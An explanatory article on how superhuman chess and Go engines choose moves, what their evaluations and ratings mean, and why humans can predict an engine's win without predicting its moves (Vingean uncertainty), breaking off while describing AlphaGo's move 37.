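# Human experts and superhuman Go and chess engines: trusting moves one cannot predict or check

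## How do superhuman Go and chess programs choose moves, and what do their scores mean?

Go and chess are two-player board games without chance or hidden information, and computer programs now play both far better than any human. IBM's Deep Blue beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov in a match in 1997. DeepMind's AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the leading Go players of the time, in 2016. Anyone with an ordinary computer can now run stronger programs, and professionals use them to prepare openings and review their own games.

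A chess professional playing a current program can be nearly certain of losing without knowing which moves will beat them. Writers on artificial intelligence call this Vingean uncertainty, which means being unsure what a more capable agent will do but confident of the result. It makes a strange move from the program hard to judge, because the move may be deep or may be a mistake. How much trust the move deserves depends partly on how the programs choose moves and what their scores mean.

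### The two games

In Go, Black and White take turns placing stones on the intersections of a grid, usually 19 by 19. Stones never move once placed, but a player can capture a connected group of the opponent's stones, removing it from the board, by filling the last empty point next to it. A group that surrounds two separate empty spaces, called "eyes", is alive because the opponent can never fill both at once. A group that cannot make two eyes or find another way to escape capture is dead, even while its stones are still on the board. Players score points by surrounding territory, and White receives extra points for moving second, typically 6.5 or 7.5, with the half point preventing a tie. The player with the higher total wins, and the margin does not matter.

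A chess player wins by checkmate, an attack on the king that no move can stop. Many games end in a draw, for example because neither side has enough pieces left to force checkmate. A win scores 1, a draw 0.5 and a loss 0.

Grandmaster is the highest title in chess. Go professionals hold ranks from 1 dan to 9 dan, and AlphaGo received an honorary 9 dan after its match with Lee. Google DeepMind's *AlphaGo*, the company's own account of the project, puts the number of possible Go positions at about 10 to the power of 170. No program can examine more than a tiny fraction of the positions in either game, so every program needs a way to choose which continuations to examine and to judge the positions where it stops.

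### Search with a scoring function

In *On the Effect of Cheating in Chess*, Keren (2026) sorts chess engines, the programs that play the game and score positions, into two broad families. The older family includes Deep Blue and Stockfish, a free program that volunteers have developed since 2008.

An engine that uses minimax search lists its own legal moves, then the opponent's replies to each, then its own replies to those. At the end of each line, it uses a scoring function to give the position a number, high if White stands better and low if Black does. It then works backwards, giving each earlier position the highest score among the positions that can follow if White is to move, or the lowest if Black is. The engine plays the move with the best score for its side. It searches to a depth of one half-move, then two, then three, so that it always has a move ready when time runs out.

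Searching every move and every reply soon becomes impractical. Stockfish's developers estimate in their FAQ that an engine searching this way, even at millions of positions per second, would get stuck at a depth of about 8 half-moves, perhaps 10. Alpha-beta pruning reduces the work by skipping moves that cannot change the result of a full search to the same depth. Suppose the engine has established that White's first candidate move leads to at least +0.30, and then finds that Black can answer the second candidate in a way that leads to −2.00. It can skip Black's other answers to the second candidate, because that move is already worse for White than the first.

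Stockfish goes much further, at the risk of missing good moves. It drops moves that look poor, searches doubtful ones only shallowly, and follows checks and other forcing moves deeper than the rest. At a nominal depth of 50, version 15.1 followed about 1.5 moves per half-move, where a player usually has 20 to 40 to choose from. The developers acknowledge that Stockfish overlooks some short forced checkmates that plain minimax would find at a lower depth. A displayed depth of 50 therefore does not mean that the engine has ruled out every surprise in the next 25 moves. It searches only a small selection of lines, although version 18 can examine over 500 million positions per second on the best hardware.

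The scoring function has changed more than the search. Deep Blue's engineers wrote theirs by hand, with separate terms for features such as material, king safety and pawn structure. Stockfish worked the same way until 2020, when its developers added a small neural network, and version 16.1 dropped the handwritten function. The network has to be small because the search calls it millions of times a second; one evaluation takes less than a microsecond on an ordinary processor. Stockfish plays better with the network than it did with the handwritten function, but its scores are harder to explain. The network gives only a total, so a programmer can no longer look up how much of a score came from an exposed king.

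### Search with policy and value networks

For decades, nobody managed to write a good scoring function for Go, partly because whether one group of stones survives can depend on stones on the other side of the board. The best programs stayed at amateur level. AlphaGo used two neural networks instead of a handwritten scoring function. Its policy network gives each legal move a probability, and its value network estimates who will win from a position.

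A tree search, that is, an examination of possible continuations before the program commits itself, joins the two. In AlphaGo Zero and its successors it consists of many trips down the tree, each with the same steps:

1. Starting from the position on the board, the program follows at each point the move *a* with the highest value of Q(a) + c · P(a) · √N / (1 + n(a)). Here Q(a) is the average result found so far behind that move, P(a) is its probability from the policy network, n(a) is the number of earlier trips through it, N is the number of trips through all the moves at that point, and c is a constant.
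2. On reaching a position it has not yet examined, the program runs the networks there and obtains a value and a fresh set of move probabilities.
3. It adds the value to the averages of all the moves that led there.

When the program has used its allotted trips, it normally plays the move it has tried most often. Go players call the trips "visits" and treat their number as a measure of how long the engine has searched.

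The second term in the formula is a bonus for neglected moves. It shrinks each time the search tries the move, and it is proportional to the probability the policy network gives that move. A move with a probability of 0.001 therefore starts with a bonus 500 times smaller than that of a move with a probability of 0.5, and the search may hardly try it. Usually this sensibly avoids wasted computation. But if the network gives almost no probability to the one move that matters, the search can take a great many visits to correct the error.

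Google DeepMind trained the first AlphaGo on thousands of expert human games, then had it play against versions of itself. AlphaGo Zero, in 2017, used no human games. It started with the rules and random moves, and learned only from self-play, games against copies of itself. For every position in those games, the program recorded how often its search had tried each move and who eventually won. Training moved the network's policy output closer to the search's move frequencies and the same network's value output closer to the game's result. The improved network made the search better, which produced better games to learn from.

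AlphaZero applied this method to chess and shogi, the Japanese relative of chess, as well as to Go. Leela Chess Zero, a volunteer project, and KataGo, a Go program by David Wu, use the same general method and are free to use. Their networks are much larger than Stockfish's and usually run on graphics processors, so these programs examine far fewer positions per second and depend more on judging each one well. Self-play does not rely on human examples, so it can lead to moves that no teacher would recommend. A program also learns little from it about kinds of positions that its own games seldom reach.

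Stockfish's developers trained version 19, released in September 2026, on hundreds of billions of positions that a Leela network had scored. Agreement between Stockfish and Leela is therefore weaker evidence that a move is good than agreement between two unrelated programs would be.

### What an evaluation says about a position

Chess engines traditionally express their evaluations in pawns. *CSE702 Spring 2025 Week 4* (2025), University at Buffalo lecture notes on the statistics of chess, defines a centipawn as a hundredth of a pawn, so a score of −150 centipawns, or −1.50, is a disadvantage equivalent to a pawn and a half.

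Stockfish's scores are still expressed in pawns, but its network's evaluations have little to do with counting pieces, so the developers tied the scale to results. According to the Stockfish FAQ, +1.00 now means a 50 percent chance of winning against an equally strong copy of Stockfish in fast games of about a minute a side. Nearly all the other games are draws. A score of 0.00 means that a draw is almost certain, not just that the two sides have equal chances.

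Next Chess Move's *Dev Builds » 20260901-1504* (2026), a log of test versions of Stockfish, contains recent parameters for the curve. For an evaluation of x pawns they give a winning chance of roughly 1 / (1 + e^((1 − x)/0.2)), from which the rest follows:

| Evaluation | Win | Draw | Expected score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.00 | 0.7% | 98.7% | 0.50 |
| +0.50 | 7.5% | 92.4% | 0.54 |
| +1.00 | 50% | 50% | 0.75 |
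| +1.50 | 92.5% | 7.5% | 0.96 |
| +2.00 | 99.3% | 0.7% | 1.00 |

These figures hold for a material count of 58. *Stockfish WDL Calculator & Visualizer*, by dav1312, counts a pawn as 1, a knight or bishop as 3, a rook as 5 and a queen as 9, so the two armies together start at 78. If the players exchange only queens and one pawn each, the count falls to 58.

Almost all of the change in winning chances happens between +0.50 and +1.50, and that is true only when Stockfish plays itself. The chess site Lichess uses its own formula, which turns +1.00 into a winning chance of about 59 percent, with no separate figure for draws. A user puzzled by the difference asked about it in the forum thread *Which centipawn calculation algorithm is Lichess currently using?* The University at Buffalo's *CSE702 Fall 2025 Week 3 Tuesday* (2025), notes from the same course, fit a curve relating evaluations to results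 in more than 100,000 positions from games between strong club players. Even players who were hopelessly behind still scored about one point in forty, because their opponents blundered. The curve also changes with the strength of the players. An evaluation is therefore a forecast about particular players as well as a judgement of the position, and a grandmaster who sees +1.00 cannot assume that Stockfish's 50 percent winning chance applies to their own game.

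AlphaZero avoids part of the problem by working directly with the expected score at its own level of play, which is the chance of a win plus half the chance of a draw. But the unit matters more for interpreting the scores than for choosing a move. According to the University at Buffalo notes, a program can stretch or squeeze its scores without changing its choice, provided the moves stay in the same order. In about 8 to 10 percent of positions, by the University at Buffalo count, two or more moves tie for the top score, and the engine's choice among them means nothing.

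A few scores are based on known results, not just forecasts. A tablebase lists the correct result of every chess position with few pieces. Stockfish reports 200.00 when a game enters a position that the tablebase lists as won, and 199.50 when it has found a forced way to reach such a position in 25 moves.

### Winning chance and margin

Go engines usually give a winning probability, and KataGo adds an estimated lead in points. The move with the highest winning probability can differ from the one with the largest estimated lead. Suppose one move wins 99 games in 100, nearly always by a point or two, and another wins 90 in 100, mostly by twenty points. A program that maximises its winning probability chooses the first, because a win by any margin counts the same, as it does under the rules.

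A program that maximizes its chance of winning can look careless to a human observer. When well ahead, it may give up several points to remove a small danger, or for nothing, because it rates two moves equally if both win 99.9 percent of the time. A professional counting territory would correctly say that the second kind of move loses points. When behind, the program may gamble on a trick that worsens the final margin, because it rates a loss by thirty points the same as a loss by one. In chess, AlphaZero likewise gives no value to an extra rook if the position is equally won without it. KataGo, a Go program, also gives some weight to the score, so it plays less carelessly in games it has already won.

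### Ratings

Chess players measure strength with the Elo rating, a number that goes up and down with results. The difference between two ratings predicts the score. If d is a player's rating minus the opponent's, then

expected score = 1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400)).

The formula gives 0.5 for d = 0, 1/1.1 (about 0.91) for d = 400, and 1/1.01 (about 0.99) for d = 800. A draw counts as half a win, so the formula does not distinguish a player who wins half the games and draws the rest from one who wins three quarters and loses the rest.

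The highest human rating in December 2026 is Magnus Carlsen's 2804, according to ChessBase's *FIDE ratings* (2026). CCRL, a volunteer group that tests engines against one another, rated Stockfish at about 3650 on its main list in November. If the two ratings are treated as being on the same scale, the 846-point gap means Carlsen would score one point in about 130 games.

An engine's Elo rating should not be taken at face value as a comparison with humans, because Elo ratings compare players within one pool of opponents, and top engines and top humans hardly ever meet in rated games. Even among engines, the rating depends on the pool and the conditions. Banks (2026), in *CCRL Rating Lists and Statistics (5th September 2026)*, reports 4093 for Stockfish 18 on one of the group's lists and 3829 on another, both for variants of chess with altered starting positions. On the first list, the engine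 Reckless was slightly higher at 4101, within the margin of error. If Stockfish's rating is taken as 4093, the Elo formula lowers Carlsen's expected score from one point in 130 games to one in about 1,700. Stefan Pohl, who keeps a separate list, fixes one version of Stockfish at 3854 and calls the unit "Celo", for computer Elo, to avoid confusion with human ratings.

Draws also distort Elo ratings. The Stockfish developers give the example of a match with 19 wins, 2 losses and 79 draws, a convincing victory that amounts to only about 60 Elo points. Test matches therefore often start from lopsided openings, which produce more decisive games and larger Elo differences. The developers write that to place Stockfish on the human rating scale, a person would need a handful of draws and wins against it, which the difference in strength makes almost impossible. Stockfish is undoubtedly stronger than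 any human, but handicap matches measure the size of the gap better than ratings do.

### Programs and matches

- February 1996: Kasparov beats Deep Blue 4–2, as Keren records.
- May 1997: Deep Blue wins the rematch 3.5–2.5.
- October 2015: AlphaGo beats the European Go champion Fan Hui 5–0, the first match win by a program over a Go professional, according to Google DeepMind.
- March 2016: AlphaGo beats Lee Sedol 4–1 in Seoul.
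- May 2017: A stronger version of AlphaGo beats Ke Jie, then the top-ranked Go player, 3–0.
- October 2017: DeepMind presents AlphaGo Zero, which learned without human games.
- December 2017: DeepMind presents AlphaZero and reports a match win over Stockfish.
- 2018: Volunteers start Leela Chess Zero.
- 2019: David Wu releases KataGo.
- September 2020: Stockfish 12 comes out with a neural network in its scoring function.
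- September 2026: Stockfish 19 comes out, up to 44 Elo points stronger than version 18 in its developers' tests.

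## How can someone know that an engine will win without knowing its moves?

People usually predict an outcome by working out the steps that lead to it. A club player about to face Stockfish cannot do that but still expects to lose, because the player knows the engine's goal and how good it is at achieving it. The idea of Vingean uncertainty has also been used to explain how an observer should interpret a surprising move.

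### Vinge's principle

The name comes from Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science-fiction writer. Arbital's *Vingean uncertainty*, an entry on a reference website about artificial intelligence, opens with Vinge's memory of wanting to write about the first human with amplified intelligence. The magazine editor John Campbell rejected a similar story in a letter that began, "Sorry—you can't write this story. Neither can anyone else." Vinge concluded that writers face this problem whenever they imagine a mind greater than their own. Arbital's *Vinge's Law* gives a later rephrasing by Eliezer Yudkowsky, an American writer on artificial intelligence: characters cannot be significantly smarter than their authors. A novelist can say that the heroine wins a brilliant game of chess, but to print the moves, the novelist has to play that well or copy them from someone who does.

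Vinge's principle is that nobody can predict exactly what a more capable agent will do. Anyone who could predict every move Deep Blue would make could play as well as Deep Blue by making the predicted moves. Deep Blue's engineers played far worse than their program, so they cannot have known all its moves in advance. But they knew that it would try to win and would steer towards positions its scoring function ranked highly.

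In *Unpredictability of AI*, Yampolskiy (2019) gives a short proof of the principle by contradiction. If a person could accurately predict the decisions of a system smarter than any person, that person could make the same decisions and would be as smart as the system, which contradicts the assumption. The proof rules out only precise and consistent prediction. Guesses can still beat chance, as Yampolskiy points out, and in chess they do so by a wide margin.

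In a comment on Arbital's *Vinge's Principle*, a reader asks whether a person could predict Deep Blue's moves by working through its computations on paper. In theory they could, but at one position per second, a person would need about 16 years to reproduce what Stockfish 18 can do in one second on the best hardware. The principle still holds even if the person has the time, because anyone with the finished calculation could also play the move. Similarly, a grandmaster with a copy of the engine on a laptop can foresee many of its moves and could also use them to cheat. The principle is a limit on what people can foresee with their own chess ability.

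### Predicting the destination without the turns

In *Belief in Intelligence* (2008), Yudkowsky asks what it means to believe that Kasparov is a better player than "Mr. G", an ordinary grandmaster. Yudkowsky plays too weakly to tell the two apart by their moves. To guess either player's next move, he would look for the best move he could find, so in any given position he would make the same guess for both. The belief that Kasparov is better could therefore seem to be mere ignorance.

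The belief that one player is stronger makes a prediction about the end of the game. Someone who thinks Kasparov is much stronger than his opponent, Mr. G, might give a 70 percent chance to a Kasparov win, 25 percent to a draw and 5 percent to a win for Mr. G. A series of Kasparov losses would count against that forecast. "Kasparov wins" covers a vast number of possible final positions, and the forecaster need not have any idea which one will arise.

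Yudkowsky compares predicting an engine's win to predicting that a friend will drive him to the airport through an unfamiliar city. At each junction he cannot say whether the car will turn left, turn right or go straight on, but he is confident that it will reach the airport. He would be just as confident if the friend lived in another district and took completely different roads. To be confident, he has to know that the friend wants him to catch the flight, can plan a route and knows the city well enough.

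The rules of chess set an engine's aim, and its past results are evidence of its ability. *Chess and Informatics* (Regan, 2017) describes how engines' results changed. Between 1999 and 2003, programs on smaller machines than Deep Blue only tied matches with Kasparov and with Viswanathan Anand, later world champion. In 2005 the program Hydra beat the grandmaster Michael Adams 5.5–0.5. In 2006 the reigning world champion, Vladimir Kramnik, lost 4–2 to Deep Fritz on an ordinary personal computer, and as of 2017 no grandmaster had played a computer on even terms in a sponsored match since. Regan is a computer scientist and chess International Master, but neither compiling this record nor learning from it requires understanding Hydra's moves.

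Arbital rejects the idea that people can know nothing about minds smarter than their own. The philosopher Nick Bostrom made a related objection to Vinge, which Yampolskiy quotes, that people could predict a good deal about the world a far more capable agent would bring about if they knew what it valued. A chess program is also limited in what it can do. In an example from Arbital's *Cognitive uncontainability*, a novice cannot imagine everything the program might try on the board, but knows that it will not reach out and knock the board over.

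### Deep Blue and RandomBlue

A player can have only vague beliefs about an engine's moves and still have a firm belief about the result. Arbital separates the two beliefs with a thought experiment. On every turn, a person estimates the probability that Deep Blue would choose each legal move. An imaginary player, RandomBlue, then picks its move at random according to those probabilities. If the person gives a knight move a 30 percent chance, RandomBlue plays it 30 percent of the time. The person therefore has exactly the same expectations about the next move whether the opponent is Deep Blue or RandomBlue.

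Some invented numbers show how far apart the expected results can be. Suppose a club player forecasts Deep Blue's moves in a game where it has 40 turns and 30 legal moves each turn. Each time, five moves look sensible, and the player gives them a combined probability of 95 percent. The other 25 look bad and share the remaining 5 percent, or 0.2 percent each. If the forecast is well calibrated, so that events given a 5 percent chance happen 5 percent of the time, Deep Blue would play a bad-looking move about once in 20 turns, or twice a game.

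The engine plays a bad-looking move only because its search has found that the move works. RandomBlue also plays about two bad-looking moves a game, but it picks them at random. If one bad-looking move works in one position out of twenty, and none works in the rest, then RandomBlue's bad-looking moves are sound 1/20 × 1/25 of the time, or once in 500. Nearly all of them are real blunders, and its chance of getting through 40 turns without one is 0.95 to the power of 40, about 13 percent.

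| | Deep Blue | RandomBlue |
|---|---|---|
| Bad-looking moves per game | 2 | 2 |
| Share of those moves that work | nearly all | 1 in 500 |
| Chance of at least one blunder in 40 turns | very small | 87% |

If the club player wins 80 percent of games in which the opponent blunders and half of the rest, they beat RandomBlue about 76 percent of the time. Against Deep Blue, they might win one game in a thousand.

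The club player cannot tell which of the 25 bad-looking moves are blunders, so they cannot give zero probability to the blunders alone. Giving all 25 moves zero probability would make the forecast worse, because Deep Blue sometimes plays one of them.

Unlike RandomBlue's choice, Deep Blue's depends on which moves work, which the club player does not know. Arbital attributes the difference to the forecaster's lack of "logical omniscience", the ability to see everything that follows from what one already knows. The rules and the position determine which sacrifice is sound, so a reasoner with unlimited computing power would see it at once. It would give the unsound sacrifices no probability, and a RandomBlue built from its forecast would not play them.

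RandomBlue is therefore only as strong as the person whose forecasts it uses. A beginner who gives each of 20 legal moves a 5 percent chance has a perfectly calibrated forecast, but the resulting RandomBlue moves at random. A grandmaster who gives blunders a total probability of only 0.1 percent each turn produces a RandomBlue with a 96 percent chance of playing 40 turns without one. A forecaster who always predicted Deep Blue's move correctly and with certainty would produce a RandomBlue identical to Deep Blue, and could also play like it.

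### How to read a surprising move

Suppose the opponent now gives up a rook for no visible reason, a move the club player thought very unlikely. If the opponent is RandomBlue, it has probably drawn a bad move at random, and the club player should expect to win sooner. If it is Deep Blue, the club player should expect to do worse than before.

How strongly they should believe in the sacrifice depends on two frequencies. Let s be how often this opponent plays a strange-looking move that works, and b how often it plays one that is a real mistake. Then

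chance that the strange move works = s / (s + b).

In the example, Deep Blue finds a deep surprise once in 20 turns (s = 1/20). If it also makes a strange-looking mistake once in 2,000 turns, the chance that the rook sacrifice works is about 99 percent. For RandomBlue, the chance is 0.2 percent. A clubmate somewhat stronger than the player might find a deep surprise once in 200 turns but make a similar-looking blunder once in 50, so the chance that the clubmate's surprising move works is 20 percent. The player should expect to lose to that clubmate more often than not, but should still usually suspect a blunder when a move looks like one.

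Arbital reaches the same conclusion from how Deep Blue chooses its moves. Deep Blue plays the move it scores highest, so if it plays *z* when the observer expected *x*, it scored *z* above *x* and every other move. The observer may have overrated *x*, but is unlikely to have overrated all the moves that looked good, so *z* is probably much better than it looked. An observer who would have given Deep Blue an expected score of 0.80 after *x* and 0.30 after *z* should, after seeing it play *z*, expect more than 0.80.

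That last step assumes that the club player's errors about different moves are largely independent. In chess they often are not, because a single overlooked threat can make every natural move bad. Deep Blue may be giving up the rook because every other move allows checkmate. The sacrifice is then its best move, but its position is still worse than the club player believed. The club player should trust the move either way, but should raise their estimate of Deep Blue's chances only if such a threat didn't force the sacrifice.

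A spectator can sometimes learn very little from a surprising move, because the engine rated several moves equally. Such ties are fairly common in both chess and Go, although Arbital sets them aside as unlikely. Anyone who looks for a deep idea behind such a move won't find one, even though the program is playing well.

### Efficiency relative to a person

At some point the gap in ability is so wide that an observer should stop backing their own judgement against the agent's at all. Arbital's *Epistemic and instrumental efficiency* calls an agent "efficient" relative to a person when it makes no real errors that this person can systematically predict in advance. The entry defines efficiency separately for estimates and for actions:

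- An agent is epistemically efficient relative to someone if that person cannot predict in which direction its estimates will be wrong.
- An agent is instrumentally efficient relative to someone if its strategy always does at least as well, by the agent's own goals, as the best strategy that person can think of.

A chess engine produces an evaluation and a move on every turn. If a player could reliably predict that Stockfish would overrate a certain type of position, Stockfish would not be epistemically efficient relative to that player. If the player could find a better move than Stockfish's, it would not be instrumentally efficient relative to them. One failure does not imply the other. For example, an engine that overrated all its winning positions equally would have a predictable bias but still choose the right moves.

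Neither kind of efficiency requires perfection. Arbital compares epistemic efficiency to short-term share prices. Prices often turn out to be wrong, but hardly anyone can reliably predict which large company's shares will move by 10 percent within a month. Similarly, a superintelligent system might misjudge the number of hydrogen atoms in a star, but a human could not predict that its estimate would be 10 percent too high. If a human can find a reason to expect such an error, the system can find it too and correct for it.

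When an instrumentally efficient agent passes over a move that seems better, an observer has to conclude that the move has a hidden flaw or that the agent's own choice is stronger than it looks. Arbital's entry, written before Stockfish gained a neural network, says that chess programs far stronger than any human still make some moves that look like mistakes and are mistakes, so a human may occasionally have found a better one. But the entry does treat a modern program as instrumentally efficient for anyone who is not a grandmaster with hours to think. Such a person will not find a move they can recognise as a mistake, and can explain the program's choice only by saying that the program rated that move most likely to win.

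*Appreciating the Power of Intelligence*, part of the online supplement to Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, applies the idea to Magnus Carlsen, who is instrumentally efficient relative to most human players but not relative to Stockfish. He may make losing moves against Stockfish, but an ordinary player should not expect to find better ones unaided. When Carlsen makes a move that looks bad, his opponent checks the board for what they have missed.

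According to the supplement, a small advantage in skill is not enough to justify trusting a player's every move. A moderately stronger player usually wins but sometimes blunders, and the weaker player can see it. The Elo formula gives a player rated 200 points higher an expected score of about 76 percent, which is enough to predict the likely winner of a match but far too low to justify that trust.

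Even Carlsen does not strictly meet the definition. In *Oracle*, Iglesias describes a blitz game in which Hikaru Nakamura, another top player, allowed checkmate in one move and Carlsen failed to see it. Kramnik overlooked a checkmate in one move during his 2006 match against Deep Fritz. Many club players would have found a better move in either position. The advice to distrust one's own criticism of a champion is still sound, because such cases are rare and a checkmate in one is easy to verify. A club player who sees one should believe it, but should not trust a mere feeling that a bishop belongs on another square.

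How much depends on full efficiency is debatable. A commenter on Arbital's entry calls it a sufficient condition for many interesting things and a necessary condition for almost none. Chess supports the commenter, since Deep Blue did not need every move to be beyond Kasparov's criticism in order to beat him. A reply in the same discussion suggests that a program must be efficient at chess to play at a superhuman level. That contradicts the entry, which describes programs that are far stronger than any human but not efficient relative to the best human players.

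### How often can people guess the move?

In most positions, a grandmaster has some idea what an engine will play. Iglesias, a chess master who built a program called Oracle to imitate human play, counted how often players chose Stockfish's top-ranked move. They did so 59.5 percent of the time in the 2023 World Championship match and 40 percent of the time in the 2023 Pogchamps, a tournament for amateurs.

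The same article reports how often two programs correctly predicted human moves. Oracle takes move probabilities from a language model and corrects them with Stockfish's evaluations. Maia predicts amateurs' moves.

| Players | Chose Stockfish's first move | Chose the imitator's likeliest move |
|---|---|---|
| World Championship 2023 | 59.5% | 62.5% (Oracle) |
| Pogchamps 2023 | 40% | 57% (Oracle) |
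| Amateurs rated 1100–1900 | about 39% | about 52% (Maia) |

The last column measures predictions of human moves rather than engine moves. The World Championship figures, 59.5 and 62.5 percent, add up to 122 percent, so Oracle's top prediction was also Stockfish's first choice at least 22 percent of the time, and probably much more often.

The championship players' moves give a rough idea of how well they could have predicted Stockfish's, although they were not trying to. Someone who predicted that Stockfish would play whatever the players did would have been right about six times in ten. Guessing at random among 20 to 40 legal moves would succeed 2.5 to 5 percent of the time. Some of the agreement is easy to achieve, for example when a player has to recapture a piece or has memorised the opening with an engine's help.

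A champion can be good at predicting an engine's next move and still have almost no chance of predicting its whole game. If every guess had an independent 59.5 percent chance of being right, the chance of getting 40 in a row would be about one in a billion. On average, the guesser would get only one or two right before the first miss.

Yampolskiy suggests as a simple rule that surprise grows in proportion to the difference in intelligence between the predictor and the agent, but these figures do not fit it well. Regan (2026), in *Chess Research and Public Interests*, puts world-championship strength at about 2800 and Stockfish 16 at 3544, a gap of 744 points. An amateur rated 1500 is about 2,000 points below Stockfish, nearly three times the champion's gap, but the share of the amateur's moves that differ from Stockfish's is only about one and a half times the champion's. The comparison is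 crude because the ratings come from different pools, but most of the skill that separates an amateur from a champion does not show up in a count of matching moves.

In 2016, Google DeepMind reported a similar figure for AlphaGo, whose policy network picked the human expert's move in 57 percent of test positions. That figure measures how well the network imitated people, not how often Lee Sedol could have predicted AlphaGo, whose search could overrule the network's first guess.

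Regan notes that engines change their preferred move as they search more deeply, so a human who correctly predicts Stockfish's choice after one second may be wrong about its choice after a minute. Stockfish's own choice after one second may also differ from its choice after a minute, because it is a weaker player when it has less time to search.

Experts probably miss an engine's move more often when several moves are almost equally good than when one is clearly best. Regan built a statistical model of human play on this tendency: the further the best move is ahead of the alternatives, the more likely a strong player is to find it. When only one move avoids disaster, it is often obvious. When several are almost equally good, choosing a different one from the engine does little harm. Famous surprises such as AlphaGo's move 37 against Lee suggest the opposite pattern to spectators, that humans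 follow an engine easily until it does something decisive. None of these counts shows what share of the misses decided a game.

Some moves that humans rarely consider matter a great deal, and others do not matter at all. Iglesias gives an example of the second kind from the games of an account banned for cheating. The player had an obvious capture that forced checkmate in three moves, but chose a rook move that forced it in two. Oracle gave the rook move less than a 2 percent chance of being played. The move strongly suggested that an engine was involved, but it made no difference to the result.

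One surprise that did matter came in a 2024 game between Vladimir Fedoseev and Salem Saleh, when Salem gave up a rook and then a queen to force checkmate. Iglesias points out that the same rook sacrifice would have been a mistake if one black pawn had been one square back, on c6 instead of c5. The two positions look almost the same, so a spectator could not judge the sacrifice by how bold or natural it seemed. Only calculation could show whether it worked, and Salem, a human, managed to do it.

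### Thermostats and pinball machines

Some readers of *Belief in Intelligence* saw nothing special in a process with a predictable result and unpredictable steps. One of them, who signed as Richard, compared Kasparov to a thermostat. Someone who sets a thermostat to 20°C can predict the room's temperature indefinitely, but not when the heating will switch on, because that depends on the weather and the number of people in the room. Such cases are common in control theory, the engineering study of systems that hold something at a target. The result is predictable because the system adjusts its actions to produce it. People know less about how Kasparov does this than about how a thermostat does, but Richard called that "merely ignorance, not mysteriousness".

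Another reader, Patrick, replied that this was Yudkowsky's own point. Yudkowsky had contrasted goal-seeking systems with the many physical systems that people predict by simulating each step. Richard answered that even astronomers can calculate a planet's position far in the future without calculating the ones before it, because they describe each orbit with a formula and then correct it for the pull of the other planets.

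Richard is right that intelligence is not needed for this kind of prediction. The RandomBlue experiment also works with a thermostat. Suppose a random switch turned the heating on as often as the owner expected at each hour, but ignored the actual temperature. The owner would forecast the switching the same way, but the room would soon be too hot or too cold. A thermostat, like Deep Blue, gets its result by responding to facts the forecaster does not have.

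The thermostat example does not illustrate Vinge's principle, because an owner with a thermometer could say whether the heating will be on. Yudkowsky's drive to the airport is similar, since a good map would remove much of the passenger's uncertainty about the turns. In chess, both players see the whole board, but a weaker player such as Mr. G still cannot predict what a stronger one such as Kasparov will do.

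One reader objected that nobody can calculate a pinball's path off all the bumpers, yet everyone knows it will end up in the hole at the bottom, and this does not show that gravity is intelligent. AI Impacts' *You can't predict a game of pinball* estimates that no intelligence could predict the path beyond about 12 bounces, however precise its simulation, because tiny errors in measuring the start grow with every bounce.

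Another reader answered with a simplified machine in which the ball falls through tubes and goes left or right at each junction. Anyone who knows the odds at every junction can work out that the ball will reach the bottom, without assuming that it is trying to get there. To predict that Kasparov will win, a forecaster needs to know that he is trying to win as well as the odds of each move. A ball that turned left or right at random with the same odds would still reach the bottom, but a player that replaced Kasparov and drew its moves from an amateur's forecast of his moves would start losing.

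Another reply was that water does not flow a little way uphill, even when that would let it flow much further down later. It stays in a dip even if much lower ground lies just beyond the edge. A chess player who makes a sound sacrifice, by contrast, gives up material now for a larger gain later.

No one can predict a pinball's path after 12 bounces, so failing to do so reveals nothing about the forecaster's ability, whereas a chess move that baffles a beginner may be obvious to a grandmaster. AI Impacts uses tic-tac-toe as an example of a task people already do almost perfectly, chess as one they could do much better, and pinball as one no intelligence could do well. Vinge's principle doesn't apply to tic-tac-toe, because an adult who knows the right moves cannot meet a stronger player. Chess and Go are large enough for a player to be much stronger than the best humans.

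## Why did professionals misjudge AlphaGo's move 37, and was it vindicated?

Most top Go professionals expected Lee Sedol to beat AlphaGo easily in March 2016. People who think a program is the weaker player naturally take its strange moves for mistakes, and some experts did so when AlphaGo played move 37 of the second game. The move has since become the standard example of machine play that humans were wrong to doubt. Stronger programs rate it as a good move, but their analysis doesn't support the popular claim that it won the game.

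### What professionals expected

The forecasts rested mainly on the five games that AlphaGo had won against Fan Hui in October 2015. Fan was a 2 dan, while Lee was a 9 dan with 18 international titles. Experts who studied the games found errors in AlphaGo's play, especially in how it took account of the whole board. Michael Redmond, a 9-dan professional who commented on the Seoul match in English, told the American Go E-Journal that AlphaGo's openings against Fan had not impressed him because he found them too orthodox and too simple for Black, who has to make up for White's extra points.

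In February Lee predicted that he would win 5–0 or 4–1. By the day before the first game he was less sure and now thought the program could imitate human intuition "a little bit", according to The Korea Times' *Lee Se-dol confident about beating AlphaGo* (2016). Hyung Gu Lynn wrote in a memo during the match that top professionals in general had expected an overwhelming human victory.

A few forecasters were more cautious. In Scientific American's *Go Players React to Computer Defeat*, Hajin Lee, secretary general of the International Go Federation, gave each side a 50 percent chance of winning after hearing more about the program. Jonathan Schaeffer, a computer scientist whose program Chinook solved draughts, would have bet on the human. He compared AlphaGo to a child prodigy who still lacked experience.

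A 5–0 result is poor evidence of how much stronger the winner is. By the Elo formula, a player rated 400 points above Fan would win all five games 62 percent of the time, and one rated 800 points above him would do so 95 percent of the time. So professionals had to estimate AlphaGo's level from the quality of its moves. But DeepMind had five months to improve the program after those games. Some of the errors may also have been harmless, because a program that maximises its chance of winning can safely play loose moves once it is well ahead.

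### The first game

Each player had two hours, followed by three overtime periods of 60 seconds. Lee, playing Black, chose an unusual opening. Redmond thought Lee wanted to confuse the program with a position missing from its database. AlphaGo had no such database, and Lee got into trouble in an opening he did not know well.

Move 102, an invasion on the right side, surprised Lee, who thought for more than ten minutes before answering. Redmond had expected something like it. He suspected that Lee had not looked for the move because Lee was not treating AlphaGo like a top human player. Lee resigned after 186 moves. Redmond thought AlphaGo's play was strong but not original, so the game did not test whether professionals could judge a strange move.

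### A stone on the fifth line

AlphaGo played Black in the second game and soon made unconventional moves. The Shanghai news site SHINE reported that one commentator had never seen AlphaGo's move 13 in human play, and that another thought its odd early moves might be mistakes that gave Lee a slight lead.

Move 37 was a shoulder hit, a stone placed diagonally next to an opposing stone, on the side nearer the centre. A shoulder hit is meant to press the opponent towards the edge. The opponent normally gains territory there, while the attacker gains influence, meaning stones that face the centre and will help in later fights.

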